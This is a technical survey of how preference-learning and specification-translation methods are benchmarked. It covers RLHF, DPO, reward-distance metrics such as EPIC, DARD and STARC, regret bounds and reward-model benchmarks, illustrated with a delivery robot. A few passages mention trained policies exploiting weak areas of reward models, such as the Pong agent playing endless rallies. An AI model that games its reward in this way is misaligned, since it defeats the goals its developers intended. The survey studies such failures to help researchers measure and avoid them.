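# Benchmarking preference learning and specification translation: generalisation, query efficiency and ambiguity

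## What is compared, and what a benchmark has to fix

Preference learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what people want from their choices between options. Specification translation methods turn an instruction in ordinary language into a formal object that a machine can optimise or check, such as a reward function (a rule that scores each outcome, higher for better), a logical formula, or a program contract (conditions that must hold before and after a program runs). Both exist because many goals are easy to recognise but hard to write down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. It is unclear how to express success as a function of the robot's sensor readings, but most people could tell which of two attempts went better.

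A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules that researchers use to compare methods. Three properties matter here besides success on the tasks: whether what a method has learned still holds in new environments, how many questions it has to ask people, and what it does when an instruction or answer has more than one reasonable interpretation.

### A delivery robot

Consider a robot that carries parcels around an office building. Its owner wants quick deliveries but dislikes wheel marks on freshly mopped corridors. The following reward function expresses that trade-off:

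R = −(minutes) − w × (metres of wet floor crossed), with w = 2.

So a metre of wet floor is as bad as two minutes of delay. With w = 2, this is the intended reward, the reward function that expresses what the person wants. In a simulated benchmark, the designers know this reward and hide it from the method.

A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions or responses. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines it as a function from each state of the environment to a probability distribution over actions. The return is the total reward over one run, which for the robot is the R of a trip. In longer tasks, later rewards often count for less. The regret of a policy π is J\* − J(π), where J(π) is the policy's expected return and J\* is the highest expected return any policy can reach, both computed from the intended reward. Regret measures how much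 the owner loses because the robot follows its learned policy instead of the best available one.

Suppose the robot has wrongly learned ŵ = 1 and has two routes to choose from in each of two buildings.

| Building | Route | Minutes | Wet metres | Intended reward (w = 2) | Learned reward (ŵ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Dry | 6 | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| First | Wet | 5 | 2 | −9 | −7 |
| Second | Dry | 8 | 0 | −8 | −8 |
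| Second | Wet | 5 | 2 | −9 | −7 |

In the first building the robot correctly takes the dry route, so its regret is zero. In the second it takes the wet route, and its regret is −8 − (−9) = 1. The error in ŵ is the same in both buildings, which differ only in their routes.

### From comparisons to a policy

Preference learning would find w by asking. A preference query is one request to a teacher to compare two or more behaviours or responses, and the teacher may be a person, a program or a language model. Shown the two routes in the second building, a perfectly consistent teacher would always pick the dry one. People are less consistent than that, so most methods treat the answer as a matter of probability. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

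P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two options. The dry route's reward is higher by 1, so the model predicts that the teacher picks that route with probability 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 73%.

Learning applies the formula in reverse, starting from the teacher's answers and finding the reward function that makes them most probable. If the teacher picked the dry route, ŵ = 1 gives that answer a probability of 27% and ŵ = 2 gives it 73%, so the fit raises ŵ. With only this one answer, ŵ would increase without limit. A query on which the teacher accepts some wet floor, for instance because the dry route takes 12 minutes, limits the increase. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, this procedure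 is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two options' features. The robot example has two features, minutes and wet metres, while a large language model computes several thousand from the text of the prompt and the response. In both cases the result is a reward model, a reward function learned from comparisons.

Two properties of the Bradley-Terry model matter for benchmarking. First, only differences in reward affect its predictions. Adding 100 to the reward of every route leaves the probabilities unchanged, so comparison data cannot determine the absolute level of reward, and it makes little sense to compare the raw values of two reward models. Second, the model implies that people almost never make mistakes when one option is much better. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic, since people sometimes press the wrong button however large the difference,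 and assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. For two routes 10 points apart, that lowers the predicted share of correct answers from almost 100% to 95%.

A reward model does nothing by itself. Three common techniques turn comparisons into behaviour.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model as a training signal. For a language model, developers typically first fine-tune on examples of good responses. They then collect comparisons between the model's own responses, fit a reward model, and adjust the policy by trial and error so that its responses score higher. This last step penalises moving too far from the starting model, partly because the reward model is accurate only for responses like those it learned from (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*). Christiano and colleagues had the same problem with the video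 game Pong. When they made all their queries at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long rallies. In their standard method, they keep making queries as the policy changes.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the RLHF objective, reward minus the penalty for drifting, and show that the policy which solves it exactly also reveals the reward:

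r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt.

In this expression, x is the prompt, y the response, π the trained policy, π₀ the starting model and β the strength of the penalty. The last term cancels because the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two responses to the same prompt. This leaves a formula for the probability of each human choice in terms of the policy alone, which ordinary supervised training can fit. Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as RLHF on models of up to 6 billion parameters. DPO performed slightly worse than RLHF in several later comparisons, according to Lambert, but developers still use it widely because it is much simpler.

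In best-of-N, the system produces N responses, scores each with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score, without any further training. A route planner that proposes ten routes and picks the one with the highest learned reward is doing best-of-10.

### From an instruction to a reward function or a formula

Specification translation starts from words. Suppose the owner tells the robot: "Take the parcel to room 12 and keep off the wet floor." One translator might produce the reward function R. It would have to supply w itself, as the sentence contains no number. Another might produce a logical formula:

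eventually (at room 12) AND always (not on wet floor).

This is a formula of temporal logic, which has operators for "at some time" and "at every time". The two translations are not equivalent, because the reward function penalises crossing wet floor and the formula forbids it. In the second building both lead to the dry route. But if the dry route took 12 minutes, it would score −12 and the wet route −9, so the intended reward would favour the wet route, which the formula would still rule out. If every route crossed some wet floor, no trip would satisfy the formula, but the reward function could still rank the routes.

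Either translation also needs grounding, which links its words or symbols to things in a particular environment. For example, something has to determine which patches of corridor count as wet floor. *Learning to Parse Natural Language to Grounded Reward Functions with Weak Supervision* (Williams, Gopalan and colleagues) describes a system that handles translation and grounding together for a simulated robot in a three-room world. The system maps a command such as "go to the chair" to a logical expression meaning "the robot is near the red chair". This expression serves as a reward function, equal to 1 in any state where it is true and 0 elsewhere, and a planner works out how to reach a state where the reward is 1.

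The training data contained no formulas. Williams and colleagues showed crowd workers pictures of the world before and after a task and asked for a command that would produce the change. The system accepted a candidate expression if it was false in every "before" state and true in every "after" state. Each worker saw three pairs with different layouts, so that the command would describe the task rather than one arrangement of furniture. The researchers still threw out 174 of the 2,211 commands as wrong or too vague. Short phrases also caused errors. For example, "go to" means "be inside" when the object is a room and "be next to" when it is a chair, and early versions of the system often confused the two.

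A reward of this kind depends only on where the robot ends up, so it can express "go to room 12" but not "keep off the wet floor on the way". Williams and colleagues accepted that limit to keep the interpretation of language separate from planning. The instructions a method can handle therefore depend partly on the formal language its designers chose, however well the method translates.

The delivery robot can fail on each of the three properties. If every comparison came from the first building, ŵ = 1 would fit all the answers and lead to no worse routes there, but it would send the robot across wet floor in the second. A method that keeps asking about pairs in which one route is both quicker and drier can use up its queries and learn almost nothing about w. Since "keep off the wet floor" may mean an absolute ban or a strong dislike, a translator that assumes a ban can impose a 12-minute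 detour the owner did not want.

### The five parts of a benchmark

Researchers had trained agents from human ratings and rankings for years before 2017, mostly on simple problems. Christiano and colleagues extended the idea to deep neural networks. People compared video clips one or two seconds long, and on eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 answers were enough to nearly match an agent trained on the true reward. Researchers then applied the method to language models, for text summarisation in 2020 and general instruction-following in 2022, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). RLHF is now one of several stages in training leading models. Meanwhile, benchmarking split into separate traditions. Robotics researchers test in simulators where the true reward is known, as in *B-Pref*, by Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021). Language-model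 researchers mostly lack a known reward and use collections of prompts with better and worse responses. *RewardBench* (2024) was the first comprehensive one, according to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models. In formal methods, the branch of computer science that deals with specifying systems and proving things about them, the usual test is whether a translated formula means the same as a reference formula.

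Scores from these traditions are hard to compare, but every benchmark in them has to fix the tasks, the source of the answers, the budget, the metric, and the way of combining scores.

A benchmark's tasks can reveal information about the goal that their designers did not intend to provide. In the standard versions of some robotics tasks, the episode ends when the robot falls over. Because this alone carries information about the goal, Christiano and colleagues replaced the early ending with a penalty that the agent had to learn about. A delivery-robot benchmark would have the same problem if trips ended whenever a wheel touched wet floor. The delivery robot's tasks are buildings and parcels, and a test of generalisation needs some buildings that the method has never seen.

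The source of the answers can change the result even when the method and the number of queries stay the same. Christiano and colleagues used both human contractors and a simulated teacher, a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. The human answers were somewhat less useful than the simulated ones on most robotics tasks, at worst about half as efficient. They were clearly more useful on a task with a four-legged robot, apparently because the instructions told people to favour clips in which the robot stood upright.

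A benchmark has to fix the unit in which it budgets human feedback. Christiano and colleagues collected roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as some earlier work, which had asked people to judge whole trajectories rather than short clips, but used less than ten times as much human time. Their method would look much less efficient than the earlier work if a benchmark counted queries, but the gap would be far smaller if it counted minutes. Specification translation raises a further problem, because a clarifying question, such as whether the owner meant a ban, also takes up someone's time. If the benchmark doesn't count these questions, a translator can look more efficient than it is.

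The metric may be regret, return or comparison accuracy, which is the share of held-out comparisons in which a reward model ranks the better option first. Language-model benchmarks typically report accuracy. In most parts of *RewardBench 2*, by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), a reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four. Accuracy and regret do not always agree, and how closely they agree depends on how the reward model is used. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every response correctly is always optimal for best-of-N. In RLHF, however, the same model can do worse than a less accurate one.

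Finally, a benchmark has to turn many scores into a few. Results vary between runs of the same method, and human answers are expensive to repeat. Christiano and colleagues averaged five runs on the robotics tasks with simulated answers but had only one run with human answers. Results also vary between tasks. Suppose one method has regrets of 0, 0 and 6 in three buildings, while another has a regret of 1 in each. The second method has the lower mean regret (1 against 2), but the first has the lower median (0 against 1). The choice between them depends on whether the owner can tolerate the robot occasionally doing badly in a building.

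## How close a learned reward is to the intended one

The designers of a simulated benchmark know the intended reward, so they can compare a learned reward with it directly. Averaging the numerical error is a poor way to do this. In the second building, the intended reward is −8 for the dry route and −9 for the wet one. If the learned rewards are −80 and −90, the errors are 72 and 81, but the robot still takes the dry route, as intended. If they are −8.6 and −8.4, each error is only 0.6, but the robot takes the wet route.

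The usual alternative is to train a policy on the learned reward and score its behaviour with the intended reward. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call this the rollout method and note that training is slow and that a bad score may mean the training failed even though the reward was fine. A good score can also hide a bad reward. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. It will correctly choose A when it can, but in an environment where A is out of reach it will choose C, the worst option. Gleave and colleagues therefore measure the distance between the reward functions directly, and this distance is zero when the same behaviour is optimal under both.

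### Different rewards, same behaviour

Multiplying a reward function by a positive number never changes which policy is best. Neither does potential shaping, which adds a term to the reward for each step:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here a transition consists of the current state s, the action a and the next state s′. The discount factor γ is the weight given to a reward that comes one step later, and Φ is any function that assigns each state a number. Designers use shaping to reward an agent for progress along the way. For the delivery robot, let Φ be minus the distance to room 12 in metres, with γ = 1. The robot then gains a point for each metre it moves closer and loses one for each metre it moves away. If it starts 40 metres from the room, it collects exactly 40 extra points by the time it arrives, whichever route it takes, so the ranking of the routes stays the same.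 In endless tasks with γ below 1, the extra terms cancel in the same way and leave only −Φ(start), which is the same for every policy.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that shaping is the only kind of added term that never changes the best policies, whatever the original reward and environment. Gleave and colleagues therefore treat two reward functions as equivalent if scaling and shaping can turn one into the other.

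### EPIC

Their distance, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), takes two steps. The first, canonicalisation, replaces each reward function with a standard version that contains no shaping:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

E is an average over states S and S′ and actions A, all drawn independently. The average of R(s, A, S′) is the typical reward for leaving s. If shaping raises Φ(s) by 5, every step out of s gets 5 less reward, and subtracting that average adds the 5 back. The term γR(s′, A, S′) does the same for the next state, and the last term removes any constant.

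The second step takes the Pearson distance between the two canonical rewards,

D = √((1 − ρ)/2),

where ρ is their correlation over a chosen set of test transitions. Correlation ignores positive scaling and constant shifts. The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Neither step uses the environment's dynamics, meaning the probabilities with which actions lead to next states.

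The delivery robot example shows how much the measured distance between rewards depends on the test distribution. If each delivery is a single choice of route, shaping can only add the same number to every route, so the Pearson distance is enough on its own. In this example, the robot has learned the reward −t, while the intended reward is −t − 2m, where t is the route's time in minutes and m is its length of wet ground in metres.

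The distance depends on the test routes, even when the robot's learned reward stays the same. If none of the test routes crosses wet floor, the two rewards agree on all of them and the distance is 0. If t and m are independent and have the same variance v, the covariance of the two rewards is v and their variances are v and 5v, so ρ = 1/√5 ≈ 0.45 and the distance is about 0.53. If the quicker routes tend to be the wet ones, with a correlation of −0.5 between t and m, ρ falls to 0 and the distance rises to 0.71.

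A distance therefore means little unless the benchmark also states its test distribution. That distribution should include situations where a plausible mistake would change behaviour, which for this robot means wet shortcuts.

The same condition appears in the regret bound that Gleave and colleagues prove. The regret of following the best policy for the learned reward is at most

16K · ‖R‖ · D / (1 − γ),

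where ‖R‖ is the overall size of the intended reward and K measures coverage. Any transition that the best policy for either reward makes, with some probability at some time, must have at least 1/K of that probability in the test distribution. If the test routes are all dry but the robot will later cross wet floor, no finite K exists and the theorem promises nothing. Where coverage does hold, the bound applies whatever the dynamics, so a distance measured in one environment can limit the regret in another. The bound is very loose, however. With γ = 0.99 and K = 1, it already allows a regret of 1,600 times the distance times the size of the reward. It guarantees that regret disappears as the distance approaches zero, but it gives no useful figure for a distance of, say, 0.05.

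### Predicting returns in an unseen maze

Gleave and colleagues also tested how well the distance predicts returns. In their maze task, a point has to get around a wall to reach a goal. They learned several reward functions in one maze, using synthetic data from a program with access to the true reward. They measured the EPIC distances in that maze, on test transitions from either random actions or a mixture of random and expert behaviour. They then trained new policies on each reward, both in the same maze and in one with the wall in a different place. The table gives the average returns over nine training runs, scored with the true reward.

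| Reward used for training | Distance (random) | Distance (mixture) | Return, original maze | Return, new maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward values | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
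| "Mirage" | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Learned rewards with an EPIC distance below 0.1 from the true reward led to good policies in both mazes, and those with a distance of 0.4 or more led to very poor ones. The preference model was further from the true reward than the model learned from reward values, but its policy did better in the new maze. It also did better than the policy trained on the true reward, which can only be due to imperfect policy training. So the experiment shows that EPIC can separate good rewards from bad ones in one pair of mazes, but not that it can rank the good ones.

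The two rewards learned from demonstrations show the weakness of judging a reward by rollouts. The method that produced them trains a policy alongside each reward, and those policies did well in the original maze, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1. Someone who tested only those policies would have approved both rewards, but new policies trained from scratch on the same rewards failed.

Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward to make their own method fail. It equals the true reward everywhere except at one distant spot, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. Random behaviour seldom reaches the spot and expert behaviour practically never does, so the measured distance between the two rewards was 0.02 on transitions from random behaviour and below 0.001 on those from expert behaviour. A mixture of the two behaviours revealed the difference, because expert behaviour gets around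 the wall and random behaviour then strays from the path. Any test that treats the reward as a black box, including a rollout, likewise misses differences on transitions that it never visits.

"Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions" compares two rewards on a grid of nine squares. Both have the same best policy if every move succeeds, but different ones if the agent sometimes slips. The EPIC distance between them is 0.27, but a rollout without slipping could suggest that they are equivalent.

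### DARD

Ignoring the dynamics causes trouble when the reward function is a trained neural network. EPIC pairs states at random when it canonicalises, so it evaluates the network on transitions that cannot happen. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. Nothing in the training data resembles this, so the network's output is more or less arbitrary. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) draws the next states from a model of the environment instead:

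C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)].

In DARD, S′ is instead a state that action A can lead to from s, and S″ is one that it can lead to from s′. The Pearson step stays the same. Scaling and shaping do not affect DARD either, but Wulfe and colleagues prove no regret bound for it. They assume that the dynamics will stay much the same in deployment, which makes DARD less suitable for a benchmark that changes the dynamics.

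In a simulated task with a robot arm, policies had an average return of 33 when trained on a reward learned from preferences and 82 when trained on one learned from reward values. On transitions from random actions, EPIC wrongly placed the preference-learned reward closer to the true one (0.165 against 0.182). DARD ranked the two correctly, but its distances of 0.064 and 0.050 barely reflected the gap in return. The difference between EPIC and DARD was clearer in a task where an agent avoids bouncing balls. There, the reward learned from reward values led to policies as good as those from a shaped version of the true reward, and its distance from the true reward was 0.69 under EPIC but 0.03 under DARD.

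Wulfe and colleagues found DARD unsuitable when all nearby transitions have almost the same reward, such as when a robot moves in tiny steps under a smooth reward. DARD then compares differences so small that noise in the reward model can dominate them.

### STARC and the disagreement over regret

EPIC and DARD both remove shaping, but Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, identify another change that makes no difference to behaviour. Suppose the recipient of a parcel is in the room half the time, whatever the robot does. A reward of 0 when the recipient is in and −4 when the recipient is out has the same average as −2 in both cases. No policy's expected return changes if one replaces the other. STARC metrics (for Standardised Reward Comparison) remove this kind of redistribution as well as shaping and scaling. They canonicalise each reward, divide it by its size and then measure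 the distance. One of the canonicalisations that Skalse and colleagues propose is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′) − V(s)],

where S′ is the random next state after taking a in s, and V(s) is the expected return from s under some fixed policy, such as random actions. The average over S′ removes redistribution, and V cancels the shaping. The calculation depends on the dynamics, though samples from the environment are enough. The resulting distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in that environment in the same order.

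Skalse and colleagues prove a bound in each direction. Let J₁ be the expected return under the intended reward and J₂ under the learned one, and let d be their STARC distance. Consider a switch from policy π₁ to a policy π₂ that is at least as good according to J₂. For any environment with finitely many states and actions, there are positive constants U and L such that:

- every such switch loses at most U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d of the intended return;
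- some such switch loses at least L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d.

The upper bound holds because two standardised rewards a small distance apart give every policy nearly the same return. Switching to a policy with a higher return under one reward can therefore lose at most twice that small difference under the other. For the lower bound, Skalse and colleagues describe each policy by how often it makes each transition, giving later transitions less weight. Expected return is a linear function of these weighted frequencies. If the learned and intended rewards point in different directions, some pair of policies has equal returns under the learned reward but different returns under the intended one, and this difference grows with the angle between the rewards.

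A small STARC distance is thus both sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret, and any other metric with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors. The same paper also proves that EPIC has neither property. This is consistent with EPIC's regret bound, because that bound is relative to the size of the reward function over all transitions, whereas STARC's is relative to the difference in return between the best and worst policies.

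A learned reward can correlate almost perfectly with the intended one and still lead to the worst choice. Suppose both rewards add 100 points if the recipient is in and subtract 100 if not. The intended reward also gives +1 for the dry route and −1 for the wet one, while the learned reward does the opposite. If the four combinations are equally likely, the correlation is 9,999/10,001 and the Pearson distance is only 0.01. Yet the robot, following the learned reward, takes the wet route and loses 2 points, the most its choice could lose. This loss is small compared with rewards of about 100, as EPIC's bound requires, but it is the largest possible on STARC's scale, because STARC averages over whether the recipient is in, which removes the 100 points and leaves two opposite rewards.

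EPIC fails to give a lower bound on regret for a similar reason. Two reward functions can give a positive reward only for one action in one state, but differ in how that reward depends on the next state. In any environment, both rank policies by how much they use that action in that state, yet the EPIC distance between them is above zero. Gleave and colleagues had already noted that no distance can bound regret from below in every environment, since regret is always zero where actions have no effect. STARC avoids this problem by measuring distance for a specific environment.

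STARC's scale is more sensible for a benchmark because the owner cares about how much of the achievable return the robot loses. However, a benchmark with many buildings needs a separate STARC distance for each one. Designers can still use EPIC when they do not know the dynamics of the deployment environment.

Skalse and colleagues compared 223 measures of the difference between rewards, using 49,152 pairs of random reward functions in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC metric above with the same type of norm. Changing the norm raised STARC's correlation to 0.873, while a poor choice of norms reduced EPIC's to 0.052. But random rewards in small random environments are very different from learned ones, and estimation is harder in larger tasks. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated STARC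 distance between the true reward and a shaped version of it was about 0.9, when it should have been 0. The estimates still put the rewards in the expected order, from the shaped version to the exact opposite of the true reward at 1.7, so they were usable only for ranking.

Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, raise two practical objections. Computing V for STARC can take about as much computation as the policy training that these distances are supposed to avoid. EPIC and DARD need samples of most transitions, but real data contain few of them. A grid of 100 squares has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400. Their own distance adds correction terms to the canonicalisation to handle such sparse data.

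### Low error on the data, high regret

During training, a developer usually sees only how well a reward model fits the comparisons. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that a good fit does not guarantee low regret, even under conditions that ought to favour learning. In their setting, the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the teacher answers exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, each decision is a single step, and the dataset is fixed in advance. The learner fits the weights to the answers and then always picks the option with the highest learned reward.

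With n comparisons and d features, the error in the weights shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n). This measure counts errors less where the data cover them poorly, so large errors can remain on options that are rarely compared. Regret can therefore stay high even as the measured error shrinks. Zhu and colleagues give a problem with four options in which the expected regret is at least 0.1 for every n above 1.

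This could happen to the delivery robot if each route had its own weight. Suppose the data contain a thousand comparisons among three ordinary routes and only one involving a fourth route, through the loading bay. The loading-bay route is worse than its rival by 1 point, so the teacher picks it with probability 27%. If the teacher does pick it, the fit gives that route a very high reward. The average error on the data hardly changes, since only one comparison in 1,001 involves the loading bay, but the robot now goes through it on every trip. The theorem proves only that such problems exist, not how common they are.

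Zhu and colleagues analyse a pessimistic remedy, in which the learner considers all the weights statistically compatible with the answers and chooses the policy whose worst-case reward is highest. On the same four-option problem, regret then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. In general, this requires the data to cover the options that the best policy would choose, but not all the others. Zhu and colleagues see their result as justifying the RLHF penalty on drifting from the starting model. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) also uses a pessimistic policy.

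Later theory involves the same two quantities, error and coverage. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) bounds the regret of always picking the highest-scoring option by the largest error on any option, rather than by the average error. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) gives a bound that combines the training error with a factor that grows as the policy's responses move away from the reward model's training data. This factor has the same role as K in EPIC's bound. Most of these results assume linear rewards with fixed features, but *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) proves regret bounds for a class of nonlinear rewards. A benchmark can check for the problem by measuring a reward model's error on the behaviour that the trained policy chooses, as well as on held-out data.

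### Without a known intended reward

EPIC, DARD and STARC all need a reference reward, which doesn't exist for real people's preferences. Gleave and colleagues suggest that benchmark creators train a proxy reward on a large set of human data and measure other methods against it. EPIC satisfies the triangle inequality, so if the proxy is within ε of the intended reward, a learned reward's distances from the proxy and from the intended reward differ by at most ε. With ε = 0.05, a learned reward that is 0.16 from the proxy is between 0.11 and 0.21 from the intended reward. Another at 0.22 is between 0.17 and 0.27, so the benchmark could not show for certain which of the two is closer to the intended reward. However, nobody can measure ε exactly without the intended reward.

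They also suggest training reward models with different methods or data and seeing which ones end up close together. A large cluster is more likely to be right, because several methods arrived at a similar answer. This only helps if the methods don't share the same errors. If all the comparisons came from dry buildings, many models could agree closely there and be equally wrong about wet floors. Most language-model benchmarks use comparison accuracy as a simpler substitute for the missing reward.

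## Accuracy on comparisons and what it predicts about behaviour

Comparison accuracy requires only held-out comparisons in which the better option is known. Random guessing gets 50%.

Accuracy gives every comparison the same weight, but a system that uses a reward model acts mainly on the options with the highest scores. Suppose the delivery robot's planner proposes 100 routes, and the reward model puts the worst one, through the loading bay, in first place and ranks the other 99 correctly. The 100 routes form 4,950 pairs, and the model gets only the 99 pairs that involve the loading bay wrong. Its accuracy is 98%, yet a robot that takes the top-ranked route takes the worst one. Conversely, a model that puts the best route first and the other 99 in reverse order has an accuracy of 2%, but its robot takes the best route.

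Researchers have tested whether such cases matter in practice by scoring many reward models on a benchmark, using each one to select responses or train a policy, and checking whether models with higher benchmark scores also produce better responses or policies.

### One correct response out of four

RewardBench 2 is the most thorough benchmark of this kind for language models. Malik and colleagues built it from 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots. Earlier benchmarks mostly reused prompts from the tests that developers run on finished language models, so a reward model's score could agree with those tests simply because the prompts were the same. To avoid this, they checked their prompts against twenty common tests and found no overlap.

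| Domain | Prompts | What makes a response correct | How the researchers established it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | No factual errors | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys a constraint such as "Answer without the letter u" | A program checked the constraint |
| Maths | 183 | Right answer | Majority vote of sampled answers, then a manual check |
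| Safety | 450 | Declines a harmful request where it should | A language model applied written criteria |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question asked | Wrong responses answer a slightly altered question |
| Ties | 102 | Any of several right answers | Manual check |

In the first five domains, a prompt counts as correct only if the reward model scores the correct response above all three wrong ones, so random guessing gets 25%. This is stricter than scoring each pair separately. A model that ranks 90% of the pairs correctly can score anywhere from 70% on whole prompts, if each mistake falls on a different prompt, to 90%, if the mistakes cluster on the same prompts.

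The Ties domain covers questions with more than one right answer, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Reward models are scored on whether they rate every right answer above every wrong one, and on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the best-scored and worst-scored right answers. A reward model that gives 9 to "red", 2 to "green" and 1 to "brown" passes the first test but fails the second, because red and green are 7 points apart while green and brown are only 1 point apart. A policy trained on those rewards would learn to say "red" every time.

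The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so one Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as one Focus prompt.

In mid-2025 the top score was 77.2, achieved by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general language model that Malik and colleagues prompted to act as a judge. The best specialised reward model scored 76.7. Models that had led the first RewardBench scored 20 or more points lower on the new one, and most of the leaders scored only 35% to 45% on precise instruction following. Scores have risen since. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) lists an official leaderboard score of 84.1 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model with 8 billion parameters.

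### Selecting responses and training policies

Malik and colleagues first tested whether their benchmark scores predict best-of-16 results. A language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests of maths, coding, knowledge and instruction following. Each of 113 reward models then selected the response it scored highest for each prompt. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average quality of the responses it selected was 0.87, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

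That figure depends on the choice of language model. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger models, but so many of their 16 responses were right that choosing among them made little difference, and the tests stopped agreeing even with one another. They therefore used the weaker model. The 0.87 applies when candidates vary a lot in quality, so someone selecting among a strong model's outputs should expect less from a high score.

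The results for reinforcement learning were very different. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model separately with each of 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard RLHF algorithm. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The best-of-16 column below uses a different set of tests, so only figures within a column are comparable.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | After PPO | Best-of-16 |
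|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage as the policy, similar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| The same, but with low scores | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |
| Same lineage, different prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
| Different lineage | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |

The benchmark identified the very bad reward models. Above a benchmark score of about 50, however, policy performance levelled off. The reward model that scored 49.8 led to a policy that scored 60.2, and the one that scored 68.7 led to a policy that scored 59.8. The three reward models from a different lineage had the highest benchmark scores and the best best-of-16 results, but PPO with them gained only 0.4 to 2.3 points, compared with about 6 for a matched reward model. Across the 14 reward models that scored at least 49.8, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO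 result works out at −0.72, almost entirely because of the five mismatched ones.

The lineages of those three reward models and the policy differ only in later training. The reward models started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the policy from Tulu 3 8B SFT, both of which come from the same base model. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues changed the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. They advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own language model rather than download the reward model itself.

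### Predicting human votes

Standard tests measure correctness better than they measure what people like. *Preference Proxy Evaluations* (PPE; Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead used human votes as the outcome. The first part of the benchmark contains 16,038 human comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous chatbots. The second contains 2,555 prompts with checkable answers and 32 responses to each.

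To see which scores mattered, Frick and colleagues had each of nine reward models choose among 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. They trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on each set of choices with DPO, put the resulting policies on Chatbot Arena and collected 12,190 votes. The best policy reached a rating of 1216, against 1178 for the original model, so people would prefer its answers to the original's about 55% of the time. Four of the nine policies ended slightly below the original model, but within the margin of error.

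Plain accuracy on the human comparisons predicted these ratings best. Spearman and Kendall correlations had almost no predictive value. These correlations measure how closely the reward model's ranking of the 20 chatbots in the data, averaged over many responses, matches people's ranking. One of the nine reward models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, had a Spearman correlation of 0.95 on hard prompts but an accuracy of only 57%, and its policy was among the four that failed to improve. InternLM2-7B-Reward had a lower correlation (0.76) but a higher accuracy (62%), and its policy reached a rating of 1204. Averaging over thousands of responses cancels out a reward model's mistakes on individual ones, but DPO learns from the individual choices.

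When Frick and colleagues looked at a reward model's weakest categories of prompt instead of its average, the correlation with the votes rose to 0.80. They suggest that training exploits any area where the reward model is weak, so its strengths elsewhere don't compensate.

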